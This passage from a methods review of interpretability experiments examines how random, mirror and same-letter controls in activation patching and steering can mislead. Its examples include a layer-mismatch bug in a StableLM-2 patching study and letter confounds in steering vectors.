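The same kind of control can have almost no effect on some prompts and a clear effect on others. Hu and colleagues swapped part of a state's direction between rewordings that Qwen answered correctly and incorrectly, and compared this with random rotations of equal size. The swaps repaired 75% of the wrong answers, and the random rotations repaired about 39%. When the base answer was right, the swaps spoiled 34% and the random rotations about 1%. A likely reason is that the experimenters selected the wrong-answer states because something in them caused an error, which a random rotation can remove.

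### Controls that end up farther from the reference

A control can match the patch in length but move the state to a different place. Hu and colleagues had this problem in Gemma 4 31B when they moved the layer 38 state of a reworded question towards its value on the original wording. Random vectors strongly disrupted answers that had been right, so the team also used donor directions, which are the corrections that worked for other questions.

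A question's own correction has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because it is the straight line to the reference state. Let $D$ be the distance to the reference, $sD$ the length of the step, and $c$ the cosine between the step and the straight line. The squared distance that remains is

$$D^2(1 + s^2 - 2sc).$$

A step of half the distance ($s = 0.5$) along the question's own correction leaves $0.5D$ to the reference. The corrections for questions reworded in a different way had an average cosine of 0.34 with the question's own correction, so a step of the same length along one of them leaves about $0.96D$. A step at right angles leaves $1.12D$, which is farther from the reference than the starting point. If the question's own correction works best, the reason could be its content or simply that it ends closer to the reference.

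Their remedy is a mirror control. With $e$ for the unit vector towards the reference and $u$ for the donor direction, the mirrored direction is

$$u^{\text{mir}} = 2(e \cdot u)\,e - u.$$

The mirror of $u$ keeps the part that points towards the reference and reverses the rest. If $e = (1, 0)$ is the direction towards the reference and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the mirror is $(0.6, -0.8)$. Both steps have the same length and end equally far from the reference, but only $u$ follows a direction taken from a real question.

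Hu and colleagues measured, seven layers later, how much each step had reduced the distance from the original run. For donors from questions reworded differently, the mirror reduced it more than the real donor direction on 38 of 48 questions. Among questions that Gemma had got wrong, the average reduction was 2.17 for the mirror and 0.92 for the donor. The answers hardly differed, with 3 repairs in 96 trials for the mirrors and 5 in 96 for the donors.

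However, the mirror control can't fix the original comparison. Mirroring a question's own correction gives the same correction, and no other step of equal length gets as close to the reference. The mirror control can therefore test whether donor directions are special once distance to the reference is equal, but not whether a question's own correction is special.

### A fault shared by both arms

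Subtraction can hide a bug if the bug affects the patch and the control alike. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) forced models to continue a question with either a right or a wrong answer, then copied states from the right run into the wrong run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's logit returned. Average recovery was close to zero in LLaMA-2 13B and small and erratic in Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2 1.6B it was about 1 at every depth, and 1.38 on control questions, where a superficial cue already pointed to the right answer.

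Marín traced this to the code and excluded the model. StableLM-2 keeps its layers in a differently named container, so the saved states didn't match the layers that received them. Every patch inserted a state from near the end of the network that already held most of the answer. Subtracting the control questions' recovery from the test questions' recovery would have cancelled much of this effect and could have left what looked like an ordinary null result. Using the same code to overwrite a state with itself would have exposed the fault, because the inserted state would have come from the wrong layer.

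Marín's reasons for the exclusion are weaker than the diagnosis. Marín argues that a valid patch can't recover the answer at the first layer or exceed a recovery of 1, but Tanyel and Ayvaz measured recoveries above 1.2 with valid patches. Also, if the two runs differ only in the final token, as Marín describes, then the states at all earlier positions are identical, and patching the last position should give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer. The near-zero results in the other two models would then need explaining. This argument fails if the answers are whole sentences, as in the paper's examples, because several positions then differ. Marín has not yet rerun StableLM-2 with the corrected code.

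### Content and pathways that the control lacks

Gao and colleagues show how the effect of content that the control lacks can remain after subtraction. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Then they kept the vectors fixed, changed which letter stood for which label, and subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length.

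With the original letters, the adjusted effect was 4.63. When the letters were reassigned, the effect on the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. So the vectors contained the letters as well as the meanings, and the random control couldn't reveal this because it contained neither. Halfway through the models, the vectors followed meaning slightly more than letters, but from 62.5% of the depth onwards they followed letters more. On another dataset of social judgements, however, the vectors mostly followed meaning.

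In a later experiment on Qwen, Hu and colleagues controlled for the answer letter. They patched the output of one attention layer and compared each question's own correction with corrections from other questions that had the same answer letter. The question's own correction repaired 16 of 37 failures. Corrections from same-letter questions succeeded in 10 of 148 trials and random vectors in none of 148, so the letter explains only a little of the effect. Controls like this test only for confounds that the experimenter has thought of.

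Subtraction also fails when the real patch activates a hidden pathway that the control does not. Take a unit like those that Liu and Chen planted, which stays off until the state's value along one direction exceeds 3.5. If a patch of length 5 raises that value from 2 to 4.5, the unit switches on and adds 3 to the logit difference. A random vector of length 5 in 4,096 dimensions typically changes the value by 5/64, or about 0.08. The unit stays off, so the control's effect is zero, and the full 3 remains after subtraction and appears specific to the patch's content. It is specific in one sense, since only this content triggers the unit, but the model doesn't use that unit on natural inputs.

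Shih's result in Llama might be a case of this. The tested vector beat every control, yet copying the correct prompt's state into the same site had no effect (−0.015). The vector came from an attention head in layer 13 and was added at layer 8, so it supplied the information earlier than the model normally would. A response proportional to the vector's length would predict a score of 0.017 × 26 = 0.44, and the uncertainty easily allows for the observed 0.824, so the vector's great length doesn't prove that it used an unusual pathway. But removing the part of the vector to which the answer was locally sensitive left the score at 0.796, which a proportional response can't explain. Shih and colleagues set that test aside because it missed a numerical tolerance, though an error of about 0.01% seems too small to matter.

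They had more success with a test that predicts a different outcome for each context. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed one hidden bit in its internal representation of the current state. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match, which wouldn't happen if the pathway only pushed the output towards one answer. The test requires a known rule for what should happen next, which most patching experiments on ordinary text don't have.
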